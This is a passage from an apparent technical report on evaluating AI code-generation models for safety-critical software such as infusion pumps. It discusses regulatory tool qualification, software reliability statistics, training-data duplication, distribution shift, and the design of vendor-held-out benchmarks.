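To calculate how much an infusion pump should deliver in 30 minutes at 120 ml per hour, the model might write `rate * (minutes / 60)`. With whole numbers, C rounds 30/60 down to zero, so the pump delivers nothing. The model could instead write `(rate * minutes) / 60`, which gives the correct 60 ml. But for a ten-hour infusion, `rate * minutes` is 72,000. On a processor with 16-bit numbers, which can't store values above 65,535, the pump would deliver 107 ml instead of 1,200 ml. The same line would work on a 32-bit processor.

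| Check | `rate * (minutes / 60)` | `(rate * minutes) / 60`, 16-bit | `(rate * minutes) / 60`, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it compile? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it follow MISRA C? | probably | probably | probably |
| Does it avoid delivering too much? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it deliver the right amount? | no | not for long infusions | yes |

The error rate for these three cases could be anything from zero to two thirds, depending on the check. A PLC study that reports compile rates, a vehicle maker that counts rule violations and a railway supplier that proves a safety property measure different things, so their percentages can't show which domain is hardest for models. A fairer comparison would report each check separately for every vendor and run the tests on the processor the product uses.

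## What such an evaluation can support in a safety argument

A company that builds infusion pumps, brakes or flight controls has to convince someone else, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, that its software is safe enough. It often does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An error rate from a vendor-held-out test can be part of that evidence, but how much it adds depends on what the rest of the argument relies on.

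### How regulators accept software today

Trust in a piece of code can come from the tool that wrote it, from the process around the tool, or from checks on the output. The main standards combine these in different ways.

| Standard | Field | Where trust in the code comes from |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | medical devices | Mainly the process. The more harm the software could do, the more design, testing and documentation the company owes. |
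| ISO 26262 | road vehicles | The process, plus either a high chance of catching the tool's errors or evidence that the tool is reliable. |
| EN 50716 | railways | The process, plus evidence that a code-writing tool's output is right or that checks would detect its errors. |
| DO-178C with DO-330 | aircraft | Checks on the output. A tool needs its own approval only where it replaces a check. |
| IEC 61508 | industrial systems | The process, plus evidence that a code-writing tool works as specified. Without that evidence, the company must control the faults the tool could cause. |

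Tool qualification means showing that a tool is good enough for engineers to skip some of the checks on its results. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an unofficial explanation from a user group of the bodies behind DO-178C, describes how this works for aircraft. A tool that generates source code needs no qualification if engineers verify that code independently of the tool. Compilers usually go unqualified because tests of the finished software also test the compiler's work. A program that turns diagrams into source code for the most critical class of airborne software must meet all 76 objectives of the highest qualification level if nobody compares the code with the diagrams. Most tools, which only check software and can't add errors to it, must meet 14 objectives.

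A code-generation model would have great difficulty reaching the highest level. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety-critical systems, argues that AI output is probabilistic and fits poorly with a process designed for predictable tools. The slides call for a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. They also raise the question of whether anyone can estimate how many false positives and false negatives an AI tool will produce. A vendor-held-out test can answer part of that question.

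ISO 26262 allows more use of such a test. Engineers ask whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the vehicle, as an error in a code-generation model clearly could. They then judge how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch the fault. If they judge the likelihood high, the tool needs no qualification. The decision therefore depends on how much the company's checks miss, which engineers can measure but may simply estimate.

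Europe's aviation regulator has taken a similar position on AI. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools may not require qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The statement covers AI tools in general and doesn't single out code. (The US regulator's 2025 notice on generative AI, FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), applied to its own employees and contractors.)

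More detailed rules are coming. According to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), the draft of ISO 22440, a standard on functional safety and AI, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The same slides list ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI, for the end of 2026.

### Why a resolve rate is not a failure rate

A resolve rate is measured per task, while safety requirements usually limit failures per hour of operation or per demand (each occasion on which a safety system has to act). The best-known requirement limits a critical system in a civil aircraft to fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such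 failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

No formula converts a resolve rate into a failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Suppose one model leaves ten such faults in the controller made by Arden, the pump company from the earlier examples, and another model leaves a single fault that stops the pump every midnight. The first pump fails about once in 500 years. The second fails about 180,000 times as often, even though its controller has a tenth as many faults.

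The same fault can also be harmless at one site and dangerous at another. The 16-bit overflow in the infusion pump example affects only long infusions, so a ward that gives short ones may never notice it. Many faulty changes in an evaluation would never go into use, because the test that exposed the fault would also have stopped the change.

### The limits of testing

A company could try to measure the failure rate directly, by running the finished software and waiting. If failures occur at random with a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the tester must run the software long enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

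*t* = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, *t* is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. One failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined whether debugging could shorten the wait. The two NASA researchers used data from a program that initially failed on 98% of its inputs. By the sixth bug in the series, the failure rate was down to 0.08%. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which for a program that handles ten inputs per second means about three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the early trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last of these alone would take about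 340,000 years to show itself. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Programmers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing each one helps less.

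Testing can demonstrate reliability for software that acts rarely or has a more modest reliability target. To show with 95% confidence that an emergency shutdown system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, a company needs about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, which it may be able to simulate in days. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

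Computing has since become cheap. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that emulators now make very extensive testing feasible, so the trustworthiness of the test equipment matters more. A test also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether each output is correct. If the oracle has the same misunderstanding as the program, even a billion passed tests won't reveal it.

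The runs may not be independent either. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) show that in some scenarios a flawless record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with a few failures. One intuitive reason is that a long flawless record can be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions.

### Proof, diversity and prior evidence

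Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither: relaxing the requirements, or giving up on showing by experiment that they had been met. Other researchers have looked for evidence that could make up for the missing hours of testing.

A formal proof can cover every input at once. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applies this to AI-written Java with FORGE, a system that uses formal verification to guide a language model's drafts. Wei and Zhu describe the resulting evidence as a step toward certification, which seems about right. The developer never has to read the formal models, so FORGE could make verification practical for engineers without training in it. But if a formal model misstates what the customer needs, the developer is unlikely to notice.

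Littlewood and Strigini raise two general objections to relying on proofs: the proof, or the software that produced it, may contain an error, and the formal description the proof applies to may not match the real product and its surroundings. In 2011, they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof should add.

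Diversity means having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and the program runs once per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions fail independently, the probability that two fail together in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the probability could be as high as 1%.

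Experiments have not supported the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. One explanation, given by Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, two versions might each fail on 10% of the hardest inputs, independently of each other, and on no others. If those inputs make up 1% of the total, each version fails on 0.1% of all inputs and both fail together on 0.01%, which is a hundred times the rate expected if failures were independent across all inputs.

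Shared errors are a serious problem for anyone who uses a second code-generation model to check the first. Two models trained on much the same public code may well misuse Arden's internal library in the same way if neither has seen it. Their agreement would then be least informative at a new vendor.

Past success can also give some confidence. If a development method has worked in *n* projects out of *n*, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the estimated chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 92%, much too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider even that optimistic, because it assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and there is no convincing measure of similarity between software projects. A company has the same problem when it extends a model's results from known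 vendors to a new one.

Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, instead uses prior evidence to support a probability that the software has no faults at all. Fault-free software never fails, so if this probability is 90%, the software has at least a 90% chance of running without failure for any length of time. That is about what is required of aircraft software over the life of the fleet. Failure-free flight tests would then add to the confidence. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini had also moved towards this view, arguing that good engineering practice is evidence that software may be perfect but little evidence for any particular small failure rate.

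The hard part is justifying the 90%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) deals with doubtful starting beliefs by considering a collection of them and taking the least favourable prediction. This protects against optimism but can't supply missing evidence. For AI-written code, some of that evidence could come from measuring how many faulty changes end up in a product.

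### Faults that get past the checks

The share of changes that reach the product with a fault equals the share that the model generates with a fault, multiplied by the share of faults that checking misses.

| | Faulty when generated | Faults that checking misses | Faulty changes reaching the product | Per 1,000 generated changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar vendor | 20% | 5% | 1% | 10 |
| New vendor, equally good checking | 40% | 5% | 2% | 20 |
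| New vendor, weaker checking | 40% | 20% | 8% | 80 |

If the company evaluated only the model, it would find that the fault rate had doubled and would expect 2% of changes to contain a fault that its checks miss. If the checks also work less well on the new code, the true figure is 8%.

Faulty changes make up a slightly larger share of the changes accepted into the product than the table suggests, because that total excludes rejected changes. If the checkers accept every correct change, the faulty share is 1.2% at the familiar vendor. At the new vendor, it is 3.2% with equally good checking and 11.8% with weaker checking.

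Checks can get worse on unfamiliar code for the same reasons models do. A reviewer who doesn't know Arden's library can't tell that a call is out of order, and an analyser may have no rule that catches the mistake. In an extreme case from *JavaVulBench*, the vulnerability detector CodeBERT flagged nothing in new projects at its default settings.

The average miss rate can rise even if reviewers are as good as before at catching each kind of fault. Suppose that at the familiar vendor, 15% of changes have an ordinary coding fault, which reviewers miss 1% of the time, and 5% break a company convention, which they miss 17% of the time. Overall, they miss 5% of the faults. At the new vendor, ordinary faults stay at 15% of changes but broken conventions rise to 25%. Reviewers now miss 11% of the faults, and 4.4% of all changes reach the product with a fault.

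Reviewers, tests and analysers should therefore go through a vendor-held-out trial too. The evaluator would take changes from vendors whose code wasn't used to tune the checks, mix faulty changes with correct ones, and count how many faulty ones the checks accept. Some of the faults should be ones that experts found by thoroughly examining the code-generation model's own work, because planted faults may be easier to spot. The reviewers shouldn't know how many faults to expect. If they miss five of 100 faulty changes, the true miss rate could be between about 2% and 11%, so the trial needs several hundred faults for a precise figure.

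The trial should measure the checks together, in the order in which the company will use them, because multiplying their separate miss rates assumes that they fail independently. If tests miss 20% of faults, an analyser misses 30% and a reviewer misses 50%, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of 3%. But the independence assumption did not hold in the experiments on diverse software. If one fault in ten comes from a misunderstanding that none of the checks can detect, at least 10% of faults will get through however many checks the company adds.

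These shares also relate to Rushby's argument. If 1% of the AI-written changes in a product are faulty, and faults occur independently, a product with 100 such changes has only a 37% chance of having no faulty changes. For a 90% chance, the faulty share would have to be about 0.1%. To show that with 95% confidence, experts would have to examine nearly 3,000 accepted changes and find no faults. Evaluations with a few hundred tasks are far too small to support such a claim.

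### Relying on checks alone

Some engineers would say that the model's error rate doesn't matter, because people make mistakes too and aviation deals with those by verifying the code, whoever wrote it. Checking the actual change also gives more direct evidence about Arden's pump than the model's average score on other companies' software. If checking caught every fault, a high error rate would only waste time.

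This argument is strong and largely consistent with DO-178C. A company can compare a language model's code with the requirements without understanding the model. Pothon, in *Dissimilar tools*, explains that verification can combine reviews, analyses and automatic checks by other tools, as long as together they satisfy every objective that applies to the output. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes a similar approach for cars. In his plan, AI tools would design the software, write code and tests, and help with reviews, while static analysis (examining code without running it) and code coverage would help to validate the results.

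Coverage is a weak check because it measures which parts of the program the tests have run, not whether the results were right. In the infusion pump example, a single test with a 30-minute infusion would run the line `(rate * minutes) / 60` and get the correct answer. That test would cover the line completely but miss the overflow in a ten-hour infusion. The Google and PLC experiments showed how many faults a weak test can miss.

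Checking against requirements also fails when the requirements are wrong. Suppose Arden's specification has the pump start after the water has been low for five seconds, but the tank can run dry in four. If the model follows the specification, its code will pass the tests, a reviewer's comparison with the specification, and a formal proof. An Arden engineer who has worked with these tanks might notice the problem while writing the code, but a model new to the company is less likely to. If engineers stop writing code, Arden may lose this undocumented check.

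The verification also has to be independent of the tool, and that independence is easy to lose when AI does several jobs. If the model misreads the requirement and writes both the program and its tests, the tests will repeat the misreading and won't catch it. Using a different model for the tests helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

The usual remedy is human review, which ELISA recommends in its slides. But EASA warns that people may trust AI output too much or too little, and that merely placing a human in the loop is not enough. EASA is right that this proves little by itself. A measured miss rate would show whether a given company's reviewers catch the model's faults.

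### Permitted uses and unsupported claims

A vendor-held-out result is most useful for planning the checks. If the model's fault rate is likely to be 40% at a new vendor instead of 20%, Arden would have to halve the share of faults its checks miss, from 5% to 2.5%, to keep the number of faults that reach the product the same. It could add a second reviewer who catches half of what the first one misses, or ask the model for smaller changes that are easier to review.

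The result can also help Arden decide where engineers may use the model. Engineers might start with the service tool, where a fault wastes time but can't flood a building, and wait to use the model on the pump controller until the checks have done well on similar code. If the model did badly on code from held-out vendors with large internal libraries, Arden could decide not to use it for changes that call Arden's own library.

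Finally, the result can give Arden good reason to run a local trial before adopting the model, because error rates vary widely between vendors or because no tested vendor resembles Arden. Bad results are stronger evidence here than good ones, since low error rates at every held-out vendor can't rule out a high one at the next. For software that can injure people, Arden should run the trial even if the model did well at every tested vendor.

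Arden should state its conclusion precisely. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) includes explicit claims among its three main recommendations, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Arden might write that experts re-examined 100 accepted changes to its service tool, all made with one named model and harness and approved by two reviewers, and found no faults. That result would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of such changes have a fault the experts would recognise.

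The evaluation doesn't support a claim about how many hours the pump will run without failing, because nobody knows how often the remaining faults would cause a failure. It also doesn't support claims about the pump controller or another company's service tool. Even a much larger test across many vendors would not make the model a qualified tool, because DO-178C defines qualification for a specific airborne system and DO-330 sets objectives that a benchmark score doesn't meet.

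A good score can't justify dropping a required check either. Under DO-178C, engineers can use an unqualified model only if they verify its output. If they stopped verifying it because the model scored well, the model would have to be qualified.

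## Changes that holding out vendors does not test

A model could do well at every held-out vendor, all of them much like Arden, the pump maker from the earlier examples, and still do worse at Arden next year. By then Arden may have a new compiler and different programmers, and its engineers may ask the model for other kinds of work. Researchers call a difference between a model's test data and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. A vendor-held-out test is designed to measure the shift to a new vendor, and it measures other shifts only by chance.

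### Copied code at a new vendor

Much of a new vendor's code can already be familiar to a model, because companies keep open-source libraries in their repositories, build products on forks and paste in code from public sites. If the model has trained on the public originals, it will score higher on that vendor's code than on code from a vendor that wrote everything itself.

The best-known count of copied files is almost a decade old. In *DéjàVu* (2017), Lopes, Máj and six colleagues compared 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects, leaving out declared forks. Máj (2023) reprints the paper in the thesis *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*.

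| | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files (millions) | 72.9 | 61.6 | 31.6 | 261.7 |
| Distinct files | 60% | 27% | 29% | 6% |
| Files left when near-copies count as copies | 30% | 13% | 19% | 3% |

The abstract says that 70% of the code consists of copies, but it also gives 85 million distinct files out of 428 million, which makes 80% of the files copies. JavaScript raises the figure because its package manager downloads libraries into a project's folder, and some programmers upload them with their own code. Without JavaScript, 58% of the files were copies. Depending on the language, between 9% and 31% of projects had at least 80% of their files somewhere else on GitHub. Holding out the owner of such a project achieves very little, because copies of most of its files may remain in the training data.

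*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) measured how copies of training files in a test set affect a model's scores. A small autocomplete network correctly predicted 55.1% of the tokens in a JavaScript test set with the copies and 49.1% without them. Its accuracy on the names of variables and functions fell from 17.7% to 8.6% when the copies were removed. Allamanis estimates that about 24% of the test files were copies. If so, the network must have predicted roughly 46% of the names in those files. Many of a vendor's conventions are in its names, so copies could hide the weakness that a vendor-held-out test is meant to detect.

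Networks with more capacity gained more from the copies. Current models are much larger, but they also train on far more code, so the size of the effect in 2018 is a poor guide to its size now.

In a large Java dataset, splitting by project cut the share of test files with a copy in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9%. Splitting by vendor would probably cut it further, but not to zero, because different companies use the same libraries. Separately collected datasets can also contain copies of the same files. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) argues for checking for this overlap, since most of these datasets come mainly from GitHub.

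The evaluator shouldn't automatically delete every copied file. Allamanis recommends first asking what code the tool will work on in practice, and Arden's engineers work on a codebase that includes public libraries. But it is a mistake to apply a result from one vendor to another with a different share of copied code. Suppose a model resolves 70% of tasks that involve copied code and 40% of the rest. It would score 49% at a vendor where 30% of the tasks involve copied code, but about 42% at Arden, where only 5% do.

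To expose this, an evaluator can scan each test vendor's files for public copies and report results for the two kinds of task separately. Allamanis's scanner collects the names and literal values in each file. It treats two files as copies if the items they share make up at least 80% of the distinct items in the two files combined, and at least 70% when repeated items count each time. The scanner finds copies with changed comments or spacing, but it would miss one in which Arden has put its own prefix on every name, so the evaluator should also compare the files' structure.

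### New releases, compilers and processors

Library developers sometimes rename an argument or remove a function, which breaks code written for the old release. A vendor-held-out test covers only the releases that the test vendors used.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write code for a specified library release. It has 328 Python tasks, up from 116 in the original *GitChameleon* (2024), covers 26 libraries, and runs each answer with the exact release named in the task. In one task, the model must draw a chart with seaborn 0.13.0 and adjust the smoothness of its outline. GPT-4o-mini used the argument `bw`, which that release had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

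If an answer failed, the researchers could show the model the error from one visible test and let it try again. They scored both attempts with a separate set of hidden tests.

| Model | First attempt | After seeing the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.2% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8% | 67.7% |

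The error messages helped the weaker models most, probably because a message like the one about `bw` nearly reveals the answer. Current coding agents routinely run their code, so they should do considerably better than these first attempts.

Some changes produce no error message. If a new release changes a default setting, old code still runs but returns a different result. Such changes were the rarest kind in the benchmark, so the second column may give too optimistic a picture of them. Even for changes the benchmark covers, visible tests can miss faults. After its second attempt, GPT-4.1 mini passed the visible tests on 79.3% of tasks and the hidden tests on 68.0%, so at least 11% of its answers were wrong despite passing the visible tests.

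Misra and colleagues chose releases from 2014 to 2023, which most of the models could have seen in training, to test whether a model that has seen several releases can tell them apart. The test is useful for Arden if its service tool depends on an old release. It doesn't show what happens with a release that appeared after the model's training ended, which the model has not seen and for which it may confidently use the old version.

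A change of compiler can cause failures that are harder to notice. Suppose Arden's controller uses the line `if (level + step < level)` to check whether a counter will overflow, where both values are signed whole numbers and `step` is positive. The C standard lets a compiler assume that signed numbers never overflow, which makes the condition always false, so a newer compiler may remove a check that an older one kept. A change of processor can cause similar failures, as with the infusion pump calculation that works with 32-bit numbers but fails with 16-bit ones.

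An evaluator can test all three changes by keeping the tasks the same. She would run 100 of a vendor's tasks with its current library and again with a release that came out after the model's training ended, changing the tests only where the new release requires it. For a new compiler or processor, she would build each of the model's programs for both the old and new ones and compare the outputs. She could also do an extra run with the release notes given to the model, which would show whether missing information caused the failures.

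### Programmers, periods and code structure

Two studies from before the current generation of models tried to separate several shifts. *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and Yang, 2021) trained small networks on Java code from seven open-source projects. One network guessed a method's name from its body, and the other filled in missing code. The table shows how much accuracy they lost, as a share of their accuracy on code like their training data.

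| What changed | Guessing names | Filling in code |
|---|---|---|
| Release, two to seven years newer | 0.3 to 2.7% | 0.1 to 2.6% |
| Author, within one project | 1.0 to 49.0% | 0.3 to 7.1% |
| Project | 4.3 to 57.6% | 17.0 to 23.0% |

Switching to a new project harmed the networks' performance the most, but the comparison understates the effect of time. Li and colleagues tested on whole releases and acknowledge that most files in a project stay the same from one release to the next, so the networks had already seen much of the "newer" code. Testing only on new or changed files would have been a better check.

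The figures for projects don't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. The name-guessing network scored between 20% and 28% on all three new projects, while its score on the projects it had trained on varied from 28% to 55%. Its score fell most after training on projects where names were easy to guess. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also have needed a network trained on each test project.

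*CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) also tested changes in vocabulary and structure. The networks read a solution to a programming contest problem and identified which problem it solved. The researchers built two datasets in Python and one in Java, and held out certain solutions for testing: those by particular programmers, the newest ones, those with unusual tokens, or those with an unusual syntax tree (the nested structure of a program's statements). The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a small network trained from scratch and for CodeBERT, which had already trained on code in six languages.

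| What changed | Small network | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | −10.3 to −0.1 | 0.0 to +0.8 |
| Period (one dataset only) | −4.9 | +1.4 |
| Tokens | −36.5 to −23.2 | −7.7 to −1.6 |
| Syntax trees | −25.8 to −0.1 | −12.5 to +1.6 |

The small network's performance fell most on unusual tokens. CodeBERT's performance fell much less overall, and in two of the three datasets it fell most on unusual syntax. Earlier training on varied code evidently protected CodeBERT to some extent, which is a reason to expect smaller losses from current models.

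Hu and colleagues conclude that changes in tokens and syntax are harder than changes of programmer or period. They reached this result partly because they picked the new programmers at random but put the most unusual solutions into the token and syntax tests. Every network also scored zero on contest problems that were absent from training, but no other score was possible because the networks could only output the names of problems in their training data.

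Neither study involved writing a working change to a large codebase, so evaluators shouldn't apply their percentages to a coding agent. But they could easily copy the studies' designs by grouping each held-out vendor's tasks by the age of the code, its main author, and how many of its names are rare in public code. If the model resolved 50% of all tasks but only 20% of those in files by one retired engineer with an odd style, Arden's engineers would want to know before using it on similar files.

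### Companies that agree to take part

An evaluator can test a model only on code that companies let her use. A startup that sells its repositories has probably written web software within the past few years, in popular languages. A maker of pacemakers or railway signals may maintain C or assembly code from the 1990s, for a processor that few programmers have used. It also has to document its changes far more thoroughly than most startups do. The old code would probably make the model's work harder, while the documentation might make it easier. We therefore can't say with confidence whether the model would do better or worse on this code than it did on the startups' code.

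A convenient choice of projects can reverse a study's result even when the statistics contain no errors. Máj describes a reanalysis of a well-known study of whether some programming languages lead to more bugs. The researchers repeated the original analysis with seven ways of choosing GitHub projects. Choosing those with the most stars (users' bookmarks) gave statistically significant results for seven of 17 languages. Choosing those whose commits had changed the most files gave significant results for 14, many in the opposite direction to the results from other selections. All of these projects were public, so the reanalysis can't show how companies that share their code differ from companies that refuse.

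Máj recommends that researchers state which population they want to describe, how they decide whether a project belongs to it, and how they sample from it. For Arden, the population might be companies that sell pumps or valves with their own control software. The evaluator would list them, invite a random selection and publish how many refused.

The refusals limit what the average can show about all the companies she invited. Suppose she invites 60 companies, 18 agree, and the model resolves 47% of tasks at those 18. The average for all 60 would be 14% if the model would resolve none of the tasks at the other 42, and 84% if it would resolve all of them. Those extremes are very unlikely, but a moderate difference is plausible. If the model would do 10 points worse at the companies that refused, the average for all 60 would be 40%.

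Many companies would refuse to share their code with an outside evaluator. The evaluator could instead send them the harness and a guide to preparing tasks, and receive only the pass or fail results and a few facts about each task. The company would need either a contract that lets it send code to the AI developer or a model that runs on its own machines. Someone independent should also check how the company chose the tasks, since it could otherwise leave out embarrassing ones.

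### Everyday requests and later updates

Evaluators often take their tasks from past changes that came with tests, but these tasks may not be what engineers ask a model to do. For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) started instead from records of more than a billion interactions between programmers and code-completion tools. They drew 50,000 of these, favouring suggestions that programmers had rejected or heavily edited, and labelled 3,000 by hand.

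They derived six kinds of task from the labels, such as using a specialised library function or translating between code and documentation. Three language models then wrote new examples of each kind, which protected the privacy of the original programmers. After automatic checks and human review, 1,800 tasks in six programming languages remained. The scores below are the shares of answers that passed hidden tests.

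| Model | All tasks | Inferring the purpose of code | Completing complex syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 37.6% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 55.5% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 40.1% | 45.7% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same overall score, but their scores differ widely on particular kinds of task. If 80% of a team's requests involved inferring the purpose of code and 20% involved complex syntax, DeepSeek would score about 51% and GPT-5.5 about 40%. A vendor-held-out result also applies only to the mix of tasks in the test, so a team with a different mix would need to reweight it.

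The low scores don't mean that programmers would see these models fail more than half the time, because the researchers deliberately favoured difficult cases and gave each language equal weight, although Python and JavaScript make up about 55% of the recorded use. Some failures may also be technical. Opus 4.7 passed only 9.9% in C#, compared with an average of about 47% in the other five languages. Kumarappan and colleagues treat this as a real weakness in C#. However, Mistral Medium 3.5 produced C# answers with no measurable similarity to the correct ones, which looks more like a fault in the set-up or the format of its answers.

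DevBench's types of task match real use, but their setting does not. The examples average 58 lines, and the model fills a gap in a single piece of code without exploring a codebase. Kumarappan and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a measure of general coding ability.

An evaluator needs a separate test of how models handle vague requests. Models did much worse when Deng and colleagues removed the detailed requirements from SWE-Bench Pro, but this was partly because reasonable solutions then failed the tests. A fairer trial would give the model the engineer's original message, let it ask questions, and have the engineer judge the result. To imitate work on parts of a product that have no tests, the evaluator could hide the vendor's tests from the agent and use them only for grading.

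Long maintenance is harder to imitate because most benchmarks reset the codebase after each task. At Arden, the model's second change would build on its first. If each change had an independent 5% chance of leaving an unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one such fault after 20 changes would be 64%. The evaluator could have the agent make 20 successive changes from a vendor's history in order, keeping its own code each time, and then repeat the exercise, starting each change from the human programmers' code. A lower score in the first run would show that the agent's earlier work had made its later work harder.

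Finally, the model or its harness may change after the evaluation. A different harness configuration raised the same model's score in Lewis's experiment, and an update could also lower it. Arden could keep a private set of tasks and run it before accepting any update. It should replace some of the tasks regularly so that its engineers don't gradually fit the harness to them.

### Holding out several things at once

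Li and colleagues changed one thing at a time, as did Hu and colleagues, but in practice several things often change together. A new customer may have unfamiliar code, recent code and an unfamiliar toolchain (the compiler, libraries and other programs that turn source code into a working product). The combined drop in performance can be larger than the separate drops suggest. For example, an agent that doesn't know a new library release may copy the way the vendor's existing code calls it, but if the vendor has only just adopted that release, the code may not contain any calls to copy.

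A crossed design tests the changes both separately and together. The evaluator would use vendors whose code helped to tune the harness and vendors whose code did not, changes from before and after the end of the model's training, and toolchains that she did and did not use for tuning. This gives eight combinations, or cells. The resolve rates might look like this:

| | Older code, known toolchain | Older code, new toolchain | Newer code, known toolchain | Newer code, new toolchain |
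|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known vendors | 70% | 64% | 67% | 60% |
| New vendors | 58% | 50% | 54% | 30% |

In this invented example, the score drops 12 points when only the vendors are new, six when only the toolchain is new and three when only the code is newer. If these losses simply added up, the model would score 49% when all three change, but it scores 30%. A test that held out only vendors would have given a score of 58%.

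Each additional change doubles the number of cells. The next table is based on 200 new tasks per cell, four hours of an engineer's time to prepare and check each task, and three attempts per task at $2 per attempt.

| Changes tested | Cells | Tasks | Engineers' time | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 2 | 400 | 1,600 hours | $2,400 |
| Vendor and period | 4 | 800 | 3,200 hours | $4,800 |
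| Vendor, period and toolchain | 8 | 1,600 | 6,400 hours | $9,600 |
| Vendor, period, toolchain and vague requests | 16 | 3,200 | 12,800 hours | $19,200 |

People's time is by far the largest cost, and the evaluator can reduce it by reusing tasks. The same task can often run with two toolchains or with both a detailed and a vague request. The eight-cell design would then need about 800 tasks instead of 1,600, though the evaluator would have to adapt them to the second toolchain.

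She could also run only five of the eight cells: the starting cell, the three with one change each, and the one with all three changes. These are enough to compare the combined loss with the sum of the separate losses. She wouldn't learn which pair of changes was responsible for an unexpected loss, but she could run the other three cells later if she found one.

Even 200 tasks per cell produce a rather imprecise estimate. If every task were separate and independent, the 19-point gap between the predicted 49% and the measured 30% would have a margin of error of about 18 points with one attempt per task. Differences between vendors would widen that margin, and running the same tasks with both toolchains would narrow it. An evaluator who can't add more tasks should probably drop the least likely change from the design and move its tasks to the remaining cells, with as many new vendors as she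 can recruit.
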